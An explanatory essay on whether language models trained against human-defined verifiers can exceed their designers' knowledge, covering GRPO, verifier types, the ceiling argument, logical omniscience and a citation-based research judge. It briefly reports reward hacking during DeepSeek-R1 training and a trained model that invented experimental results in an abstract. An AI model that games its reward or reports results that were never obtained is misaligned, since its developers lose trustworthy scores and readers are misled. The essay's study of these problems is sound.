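# Can reinforcement learning against a human-defined verifier exceed what its designers know?

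## How a model is trained against a verifier

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, most of it by people. The result is called a base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they then give the base model questions, score its answers automatically, and adjust it so that answers like the successful ones become more likely. A program or procedure called the verifier does the scoring, usually by accepting or rejecting each answer. The designers are the people who define the verifier and choose the questions.

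Developers have used the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and some of the resulting models score above the average human contestant in mathematics competitions. People disagree about whether such a model can also learn something its designers do not know. One reason for doubt is that people wrote the verifier, and it alone determines what counts as success during training. How much this limits the model depends a good deal on what the verifier checks answers against.

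### One training step

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, uses the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The right answer is 77. A training step begins by sending this question to the model several times. The attempts differ because language models pick each word partly at random. Suppose that of eight attempts, two end in 77, some of the others count 1 as a prime and reach 78, and some leave out 19 and reach 58.

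The model writes its final answer inside a box, and the verifier extracts that answer and compares it with the correct one, 77. The verifier checks only the answer, so an attempt that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out gets the same reward as one with correct working. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as $r = V(x, y)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the model's whole response and $r$ is 1 or 0. Training aims to raise the average of $r$ over all the questions.

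Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its word probabilities, so that the two accepted attempts become more probable and the six rejected ones less. The cycle repeats with other questions and later returns to this one. Lambert notes that training can go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, and that the improvement carries over to questions that were not in the training set. In the pure form of the method, nobody gives the model a worked solution. It learns from text it generated itself, and receives only the question and a verdict on each attempt.

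How strongly each attempt counts depends on the algorithm. The workhorse is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives every attempt a weight, its "advantage", by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

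Here $G$ is the number of attempts. With 2 of 8 accepted, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each accepted attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each rejected one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every word in the attempt, and a negative one pushes it down. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

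| Accepted | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of an accepted attempt | Advantage of a rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

A lone success gets a large weight but does not necessarily move the model the most. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the whole update for a question equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the contrast between the accepted and rejected attempts. The model therefore learns most from an even split, where the standard deviation is largest. It learns nothing when its attempts all succeed or all fail, because every reward equals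 the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, so implementers add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

Unanimous groups are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% when the model makes eight attempts per problem. If the model's chance of success on a problem is $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, that is 66% with 8 attempts and about 4% with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, even 64 attempts all fail more than 99% of the time. Two later variants, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards unanimous groups and samples more, still get no training signal from a group of failures. So it matters whether the base model can already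 solve a problem occasionally, which researchers measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### From Tülu 3 to 2026

Lambert remarks that updating a system according to whether its answer was right is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several groups had tried it on language models by 2023, but the name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced that model with a checking function. Of their 29,946 training prompts, half were mathematics problems with known answers and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could check. They trained with an older algorithm, PPO,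 which needs an extra network to estimate how well an attempt is going. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%.

The team nearly called the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. Lambert says they preferred "verifiable" because many different outputs can be correct in programming or in following exact instructions, and a function can check them without comparing them to one reference answer.

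Training against a verifier spread with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek reported training a base model this way without first having it copy human-written solutions. The company's researchers suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit the model to the level of its examples. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American math contest whose answers are all numbers, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

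In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, and they describe its extension to medicine, science and open-ended writing. A program can rarely determine whether an essay is good, so developers in these fields rely instead on lists of criteria and on other language models as judges.

### What settles the verdict

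Practitioners tend to sort rewards by how the score is produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about this kind of training, separates scores that a deterministic program computes from scores that a trained model predicts. This distinction helps with choosing tools, since the programs take little compute and give the same result every time. It is less useful for working out what designers know. A program that compares a number with 77 and a program that checks a proof are both deterministic, but only the comparison requires that somebody has already solved the problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, is more useful here because it examines who supplies the judgement. Verifiers can be divided into four kinds on that basis.

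An **answer-key verifier** compares the output with an answer that its designers already hold, as a teacher does when marking a multiple-choice test from a key. The standard example in machine learning is the GSM8K check in Tülu 3, which extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. The verdict therefore depends on an answer that was worked out in advance. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such an answer "privileged information" and points out that without it, checking a solution to a competition problem is almost as hard as finding one.

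A **rule verifier** checks whether the output meets a stated condition, without using a reference answer. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes, even if they haven't solved it. Small functions check the instruction-following half of the Tülu 3 data this way, one for each type of constraint. The person who stated the condition may not know what output would satisfy it.

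Unit tests, the usual verifier for computer programs, share features with both answer keys and rules. To check a function for the Fibonacci numbers, Lambert runs it on a few inputs and requires, for example, that the tenth number be 55. Each such test is a small answer key. But the designers have no program to compare with, and they accept any program that passes, so on balance unit tests belong with the rules. They check a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to test.

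An **outcome verifier** scores a model's output using an event or a measurement. For example, developers can score a model's election forecasts after the votes are counted, or reward a model that writes programs according to how fast those programs run on a real machine. Designers still choose what to measure and when, but they don't decide the result and may not be able to predict it.

A **judgement verifier** relies on people's opinions, or on a model trained to predict them. Judges at a diving competition are an everyday example. For general requests, where no program can check helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model supplied the preferences by comparing each pair four times, so they reflected human preferences only indirectly. More recent designs still rely on opinion but split it into parts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good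 Enough* (2026) describes a judge that marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet and adds up the weighted marks. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, a language model prompted to answer yes or no.

A single training run can use several kinds of reward. The last reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeek-R1* kept programmatic checks for mathematics and code and added preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The team found that using preference-based rewards for more steps could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the responses improving.

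The same task can also be checked by different verifiers, which require different knowledge from people. For example, a model might be asked how many ways eight queens can be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A designer who knows that the answer is 92 can store the number and compare the model's answer with it. One who doesn't know it can state the problem in a formal language, ask the model for a number and a proof, and run the proof through a checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows. Another could send written solutions to a panel of mathematicians and go by their vote. The answer key requires a designer who knows the answer, the proof checker requires one who can state the problem exactly, and the panel requires people who can recognise a sound argument.

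These verifiers also fail in different ways. The answer key accepts a lucky guess. The proof checker, as Gupta and Joshi observe, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not capture the problem its author had in mind. A panel can miss a gap in a well-written argument.

### Accepting the wrong answer, rejecting the right one

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong output, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a right one. Researchers often call these false positives and false negatives. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, so the two rates have different denominators.

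A verifier can reject a correct answer for a trivial reason. If the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a program that compares strings of characters will reject the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a program comparing final answers rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. These figures apply to the specific checkers and problems tested, and other checkers of the same type behave differently.

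Whether a verdict is a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on a standard of correctness outside the verifier. Accepting a response that reaches 77 through bad arithmetic is a false acceptance if the designers care about the reasoning, but not if they care only about the final number. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If someone had typed 78 into the key for the prime-number question, the verifier would falsely reject every response of 77 and falsely accept every response of 78, even though it was working as designed.

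GRPO treats a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts the same as a correct one. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, just as a lone correct attempt would, and the model becomes more likely to produce it again.

### Training against search

A verifier can also be useful without any training. One can have a fixed model generate many candidate solutions to one problem and keep whatever scores best. In AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, language models propose programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones serve as starting points for the next round. People cite both these successes and results from RLVR as evidence about whether models can surpass their designers, but the two show different things.

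*Rethinking Verifiability* contrasts search, which needs a verifier for the problem while it is being solved, with RLVR, which needs one only for the training questions. After RLVR training, the model answers new questions without a verifier, so anything it gained has to be in its parameters. If a search finds a solution that nobody knew, it does so by combining the model, the verifier and a large number of attempts. The model alone may be no more likely to produce that solution afterwards than it was before.

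People also say that a reasoning model "searches" when it tries an approach in its written working, drops it and tries another. No outside verifier checks these attempts. The model relies on what it learned in training to judge whether an approach is failing, and that judgment may be wrong.

Developers can also combine the two methods by training a model on the solutions that a search has found, so that the next search starts from a better model. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, improved in roughly this way.

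## The argument that training stops at the designers' knowledge

The rules of Go decided who won AlphaGo Zero's games, so its developers didn't need to know which moves were good. Developers who want a model to diagnose patients or assess research have no such rules, and they often build the verifier out of what people already think. According to the ceiling argument, a model trained against a verifier ends at most at its designers' knowledge. The argument has four premises:

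1. A verifier accepts only what its designers already know to be right.
2. Training leads the model to give what the verifier accepts, mistakes included.
3. The model can find only answers within reach of the base model, which learned from human text.
4. The verifier changes only when its designers learn something new.

"Know" has to be read loosely here, as "believe, after whatever checking they did". Nobody can know something false, so a verifier that accepted only what its designers strictly knew would contain no mistakes for the model to learn. With the looser reading, the premises are consistent, and the limit is what the designers believe, including their false beliefs.

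On that reading the core of the argument is short. Let $D$ be the answers the designers believe, $P$ the answers that pass the verifier, and $M$ the answers the model gives once training is complete. Premise 1 is $P \subseteq D$ and premise 2 is $M \subseteq P$, so

$$M \subseteq P \subseteq D.$$

This argument doesn't depend on how good the base model is. Even if the model could produce any answer, training would make every answer outside $D$ rarer until only answers inside $D$ remained.

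Premise 3 supports a separate ceiling. Even a verifier that accepted every true answer and no false one could not reward a true answer that the model never produces. But the base model learned from the writing of a great many people, so a team of programmers can train a model that answers questions about Portuguese inheritance law, a subject they know nothing about. Premise 3 therefore supports a limit at what people in general have written, rather than at what the designers know, and only if the base model cannot combine things people wrote into something nobody wrote.

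Premise 4 addresses the objection that verifiers improve, even if today's verifier may limit the model to today's beliefs. If verifiers improve only when their designers learn something, the model can advance as its designers do but never exceed what they know. For the model to exceed their knowledge, the verifier would have to improve in some other way, for instance through the model's own discoveries.

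Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. The verifier scores only the training questions, so nothing in training guarantees $M \subseteq P$ for any others. A defender of the argument has to assume that the model's learned behaviour carries over, so that on a new question it gives the answer its designers would have accepted. That assumption about how models generalise could be false, since the model might do worse or better than its designers on new questions.

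### Prejudgement and grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a narrower claim about rewards based on what they call "human prejudgement", where an expert judges a system's proposal before anyone has seen the consequences. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning.) They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", since the system cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. Later in the chapter they drop the qualification "usually" and write of human-centred reinforcement learning in general that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

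Silver and Sutton contrast prejudgement, in which people judge an action before seeing its consequences, with grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a system that looks for stronger materials could earn it from measured tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, the report is grounded, while an expert who rates the recipe without baking it is prejudging. In this report's terms, Silver and Sutton see a ceiling on training with judgement verifiers but not with outcome verifiers, which include the eater's report.

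Silver and Sutton's position on answer keys is less clear. They warn that a system trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' fallacies, yet they praise *DeepSeek-R1*, whose training in mathematics relied on stored answers, as a success of self-generated data. They are plainly optimistic about proof checkers. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton credit this with letting it explore beyond existing proofs. It would therefore be wrong to cite them for the whole ceiling argument, because they assert something like premises 1 and 2 for prejudgement but reject the conclusion for other rewards.

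Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol illustrates their worry. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls that the human experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. Kahn points out that human raters of the kind who score language models might have given it a thumbs-down. If a model proposed eight moves and the raters rejected only this one, GRPO would strongly penalize the best move in the group. The experts appreciated the move only after it had helped AlphaGo win, which is the order of events in premise 4.

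Kahn also reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company that aims to build superintelligence. Silver now has a commercial stake in the view that language models are limited, which is a reason to check the argument but not evidence against it.

Silver has since illustrated the view with a thought experiment about a flat earth and language models that have no contact with the world, in an interview that *Wired* published on 27 April 2026. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay that discusses the interview, Silver believes that language models are fundamentally limited by their dependence on human data, and that the next major advance will come from systems that learn through action and trial and error.

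A model trained only on the writing of people who believe the earth is flat will presumably answer that the earth is flat. This example has no verifier, so by itself it supports only premise 3. To make it an argument about verifiers, we have to add designers who share the belief and whose verifier judges answers by it. For example, they might write an answer key in which a ship that keeps sailing west reaches the edge. If the model answers in one of many attempts that the ship comes back from the east, the verifier rejects that answer and training makes it rarer. The argument also requires that nobody corrects the key unless they first stop believing the earth is flat.

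The designers' false belief does not by itself limit what the model can learn. If the same designers scored predictions of noon shadows in a hundred towns against actual measurements, a model that calculated with a spherical earth would score higher than one that assumed a flat earth, even if the designers still believed the earth was flat.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* gives a historical example that does include something like a verifier, with expert answers serving as the answer key. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained on "human thoughts and expert answers" from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of animism, one from 1,000 years ago in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. They add that people moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results.

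### What it would mean to exceed the designers

People who disagree about the ceiling are sometimes talking about different achievements. A model might exceed its designers by

- answering questions they never answered,
- producing something they can check but could not produce,
- being right where they are wrong, or
- having better standards than theirs.

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, giving an answer its engineers never worked out. The engineers could have found the product with pencil and paper in a few minutes, so the calculator is faster than they are but produces nothing they could not.

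A calculator can also be right where its designers are wrong. If an engineer misremembers 7 × 8 as 54, his calculator will still display 56, because he built in the rule for multiplication correctly and only made a mistake in applying it himself. If he had got the rule wrong, the calculator would have repeated his error, because it has only the rules he gave it.

A device that does exactly what its designers specified can contradict some of their beliefs if the rule they specified is sound but they are wrong about one of its consequences. The chain $M \subseteq P \subseteq D$ fails for the calculator because it gives 56, while $D$ contains 54.

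A pupil marked from a faulty answer key is closer to a model in training. Suppose a teacher sets twenty multiplication questions, and the key has 54 for 7 × 8. The pupil never sees the key, only ticks and crosses. One pupil works out how to multiply from the other nineteen questions, writes the correct answer, 56, and scores nineteen. Another pupil cares only about ticks. After enough rounds he discovers that 54 earns one, treats it as an exception, and scores twenty. Premise 2 implies that training produces the second pupil. The marking does favour him, but only by one tick in twenty, and how often models learn such exceptions has to be measured in experiments with deliberately corrupted answers.

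The first pupil applies her teacher's standard more consistently than the person who typed the key, but her standard is no better than the teacher's. Suppose instead that the teacher's standard is wrong because the teacher sincerely believes that any number divided by zero is zero, and marks that way every time. No pattern in the ticks could then lead the pupil to the truth. She would need something else, such as noticing that if 5 ÷ 0 were 0, then 0 × 0 should equal 5. A language model's training data might have included that objection before reinforcement learning began, but the verifier would reject every answer based on it.

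The four achievements therefore need different evidence. A model that solves competition problems its designers have never seen can answer new questions, as the calculator does, but it might still miss a mistake its designers all share.

### Does knowing the rules mean knowing what follows?

A defender of the ceiling argument could argue that even the calculator gave its engineers nothing new. The engineers knew the rules of multiplication, and the product follows from those rules, so in a sense they already knew the product. If that reply works for multiplication, it also works for proof checkers, since a proof only shows what follows from axioms that people had already accepted.

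This reply faces what philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience, which arises in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes the usual treatment, in which a person knows a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible given their current information. Anything that follows logically from that statement is also true in all of those worlds, so by this definition the person knows it too. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win, but nobody does.

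The logician Jaakko Hintikka, who had championed this treatment since 1962, called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989). Finding something better is difficult. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four repairs. Roughly, one can list the sentences a person knows, require that the person be aware of a statement in order to know it, count only what the person has an algorithm to work out, or allow "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic fail. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as crediting people with the consequences we can reasonably expect them to draw from what they know, but not with every consequence.

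The repair based on algorithms best suits the question about verifiers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance as $(40+3)(40-3) = 1600 - 9$. They are likely to get stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having an internal method that can answer questions of some kind "in a reasonable amount of time".

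This is close to the position of someone who designs a rule verifier. A designer who can multiply can write a program that accepts two numbers greater than 1 if their product is 1591, without knowing the factors. On Aaronson's account, the designer knows how to check an answer without knowing how to find one.

Knowledge of methods doesn't run into the same trouble. Someone who can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ quickly can also compute $f(g(x))$ quickly, but Aaronson explains why adding such steps doesn't eventually let a person compute everything. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a list of rules of this kind that generates exactly the functions an ordinary computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Multiplication is one of these functions, and as far as anyone knows, factoring is not. It is therefore not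 arbitrary to say that the calculator's engineers knew how to get its answers, and that the designers of a machine that factored enormous numbers might not know how to get theirs.

It also matters what tools the designers may use. Aaronson asks in passing why pencil and paper should count as part of a person's abilities if a computer does not. If designers may use any program they own, they may use the trained model, and then by definition no model could exceed them. The fair comparison is with the designers before training, using the tools they had then.

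For a verifier such as a proof checker, premise 1 is true only if "know" is read so broadly that the argument's conclusion is uninteresting. If designers know everything that follows from rules they accept, then a proof checker does accept only what they know. But by that standard, mathematicians in 1900 already knew Fermat's Last Theorem, more than ninety years before anyone proved it, so the designers' knowledge hardly limits anything. If designers know only what they could work out in a reasonable time, the limit would matter, but a proof checker can accept results beyond it, so premise 1 is false.

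Mathematics is also evidence against Silver and Sutton's remark that, without grounding in real-world data, any system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". AlphaProof, their own example, learned from a proving system that uses no data from the physical world. A system can go beyond existing human knowledge by working out results that people have not.

### When opinion settles the verdict

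A proof checker can accept a proof that the person who wrote the checker didn't expect. Premise 1 is true almost by definition for judgement verifiers, because a panel of judges can't accept an idea that they think is bad. Answer keys are an intermediate case. Their mistakes are often isolated, like the one wrong entry in twenty, and the correct entries may teach a method that gives the right answer even where the key is wrong. Judges who share a misconception make the same mistake every time, like the teacher who divides by zero. The ceiling argument is strongest when the judges' opinion decides the reward and no measurement can contradict them.

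Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built something close to this case on a large scale. They wanted a model that could tell promising research from unpromising research, and used citations as the signal. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024 on the preprint server arXiv. Each pair matched two papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and the more cited one had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. About 83% of the pairs were in physics.

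They then trained language models, called Scientific Judge, using GRPO with eight attempts at each pair. The model receives both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. On a test set of 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, training raised the accuracy of a judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best of the untrained comparison models, scored 81.6%, a difference of about eleven pairs that could be due to chance.

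The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the same paper when they swapped the order. Coin flips would score 25% on this test, and a model that always answered "A" would score zero. Much of the largest improvement, from 5.3% to 61.9% for the smallest model, must therefore have come from learning to ignore which paper came first.

Tong and colleagues make a serious case that the judge learned something general. They tested it on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended, using citation counts from July 2026. Training raised the larger judge's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1%. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on the 194 pairs published after the base model's release, so earlier exposure to the papers doesn't explain the gain. To test unseen fields, they trained a separate version on computer science alone, and it improved from 79.9% to 83.3%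 in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The judge trained on all the arXiv fields also improved on biology preprints, from 65.0% to 70.6%, though that is a difference of nine pairs out of 160. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when both papers in a pair shared an author, or when their topics closely matched, so famous names and fashionable topics don't explain all of the improvement.

These results count against premise 1 in its literal form. Tong and colleagues assembled data that ended in 2024, so they did not know how readers would receive papers from 2025, but the judge predicted this fairly well. When the question is which paper will have more citations, citation counts are the outcome being predicted, and the judge can be right about them where its designers would guess wrong.

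They are a different matter for the question "which paper is right?" A citation records that another author found a paper worth mentioning. An author who cites a paper to refute it adds one to its count, just as an author who builds on it does, and a correct result that nobody notices adds nothing. Tong and colleagues themselves speak of "community reception" and a "community verdict". They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as the sum of the new citations it can expect in each year $t$ after publication:

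$$I(p) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

The judge's reward does not depend on whether the paper's claims are true. If a field undervalues a correct idea, training rewards the judge for undervaluing it too.

The evidence of generalisation doesn't remove this limit, because every test used another measure of how papers were received. The judge improved at predicting peer reviewers' scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%, and online attention, from 78.1% to 86.3%. But reviewers' scores are opinions, and the researchers note that the attention score doesn't measure scientific quality. A judge that had learned only what scientists like would probably also do well on these tests. It would differ from a judge that recognised good science on papers that the community misjudges, and none of the tests isolates those.

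Tong and colleagues could answer with Hume's view, which they cite, that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. If good taste in research is simply what the community settles on, a judge that matches the community's verdict misses nothing. This is plausible for questions about what is interesting or worth pursuing, but much less plausible for whether a method works. Even on impact, they concede that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential later.

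In a second stage, a judge with 4 billion parameters provided the reward for training another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. The model read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compared every pair of ideas, 28 in all, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. The argument for a ceiling is stronger here because the ideas had no citations of their own and the only reward was a prediction of how people would receive them.

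To test the result, three other language models voted on which of two ideas would get more citations. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat the model it started from 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on source papers from later in the year. When the researchers trained the same model against a judge that had never seen the citation pairs, it still won 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% on the later papers, so the citation data explain only part of the improvement.

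Nobody carried out any of the proposed research, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. They print one idea that Scientific Thinker wrote in response to a paper on the limits of RLVR. According to its abstract, the new method finds previously inaccessible correct answers, but the tests it cites as confirmation in mathematics, programming and science were never run. The model had been instructed to write an abstract like a typical academic paper's, and the version from before training also made up results. The judge that supplied the rewards and the models that voted saw only titles and abstracts, so they could not check whether a claimed result was real.

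## Verifiers that state a rule instead of an answer

Anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in under a minute with pencil and paper. Starting from 8,051 and finding the two factors takes longer. The obvious method is to try each prime number in turn, and because 83 is the twenty-third prime, twenty-two divisions fail before one works. (Someone lucky might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and get both factors at once.)

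A one-line verifier can check any proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, and the same rule works for a number that the designer doesn't know how to factor. If the factors are primes of 300 digits each, a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let today's computers recover them from the product.

Premise 1 of the ceiling argument was that a verifier accepts only what its designers already know to be right. This verifier accepts the right factors even if no one has known them before. Premise 1 is therefore false here, unless designers count as knowing everything that follows from the rules of arithmetic. How much that matters depends on how many worthwhile problems can be checked by a rule like this, and on whether training or search can find answers that satisfy it.

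### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Computer scientists have studied such problems since the 1970s under the name NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 100?", the number 83 is a certificate. In symbols, if $L$ is the set of questions of some type whose answer is yes, then $L$ is in NP when there are a polynomial-time checking program $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

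$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x, w) = 1.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $w$ is the certificate, and the bars stand for length. The reward in RLVR has the same form, since the verifier takes a question and a response and returns 1 or 0. The definition doesn't specify how to find $w$. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

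Formal proofs fit the definition too. For the question "does this statement have a proof of at most a million symbols?", the certificate is the proof and $V$ is a proof checker. (Strictly, the length of the question has to include the million symbols allowed for the proof.) A certificate can only confirm that the answer is yes. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but a thousand failed attempts to solve it don't show that it has none.

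*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, applies the idea to everyday tasks. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, is often as much work as adding them. Other proposals are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people good would take years.

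Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The score ranks solutions by how good they are.

His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. None of the five conditions requires anyone to have a solution in advance. If the law is even roughly right, premise 1 fails for many tasks.

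The evidence for the law is weaker than the name suggests. Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Factoring a 600-digit number also meets the first four conditions about as well as any task could, but training on it would be hopeless. It fails only the fifth condition, because a guess one digit away from a factor scores the same as any other wrong guess.

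The fifth condition matters because GRPO updates the model according to how each answer's reward compares with the average for its group. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. Suppose the smallest found so far has side 3.95, and a model proposes four arrangements that need sides of 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0. A verifier that accepts only new records rejects all four, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the reward is instead the negative of the side length, the mean is −4.15 and the standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The model moves towards tighter arrangements even though none of the four is a record. The designer has to know how to measure a hexagon and test for overlaps, but not how to pack hexagons well.

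An arrangement that fits shows that a hexagon of that size is big enough, but not that it is the smallest that would work. So the verifier can measure progress on Wei's problem but can't confirm that someone has solved it.

Wei also counts answer keys as a way to make a task easier to verify, but someone has to solve a competition problem before writing its answer key.

### What a proof checker certifies

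Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and ultimately from a few axioms. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

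When Lean accepts a file, it confirms that the code proves the formal statement in that file, but not that an English version of the proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the original equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. The model found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the English proof that the user supplied is still wrong.

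A designer who uses Lean as a verifier for training avoids this problem by asking for the Lean proof directly and rewarding nothing else. However, Lean rejects any correct argument that isn't written in its language. Developers can train a grader for ordinary written proofs on marks that people have given, but its verdicts then depend on human judgement again.

### From Go to problems nobody had solved

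Games are the simplest case. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on training AI systems that people can't easily evaluate, Leike (2023) gives the example of chess, where the developers only have to check who won. AlphaGo Zero, which combined training with search, also learned from game results. Go is unusually convenient because every finished game has a result and a computer can play as many games as its owners can pay for.

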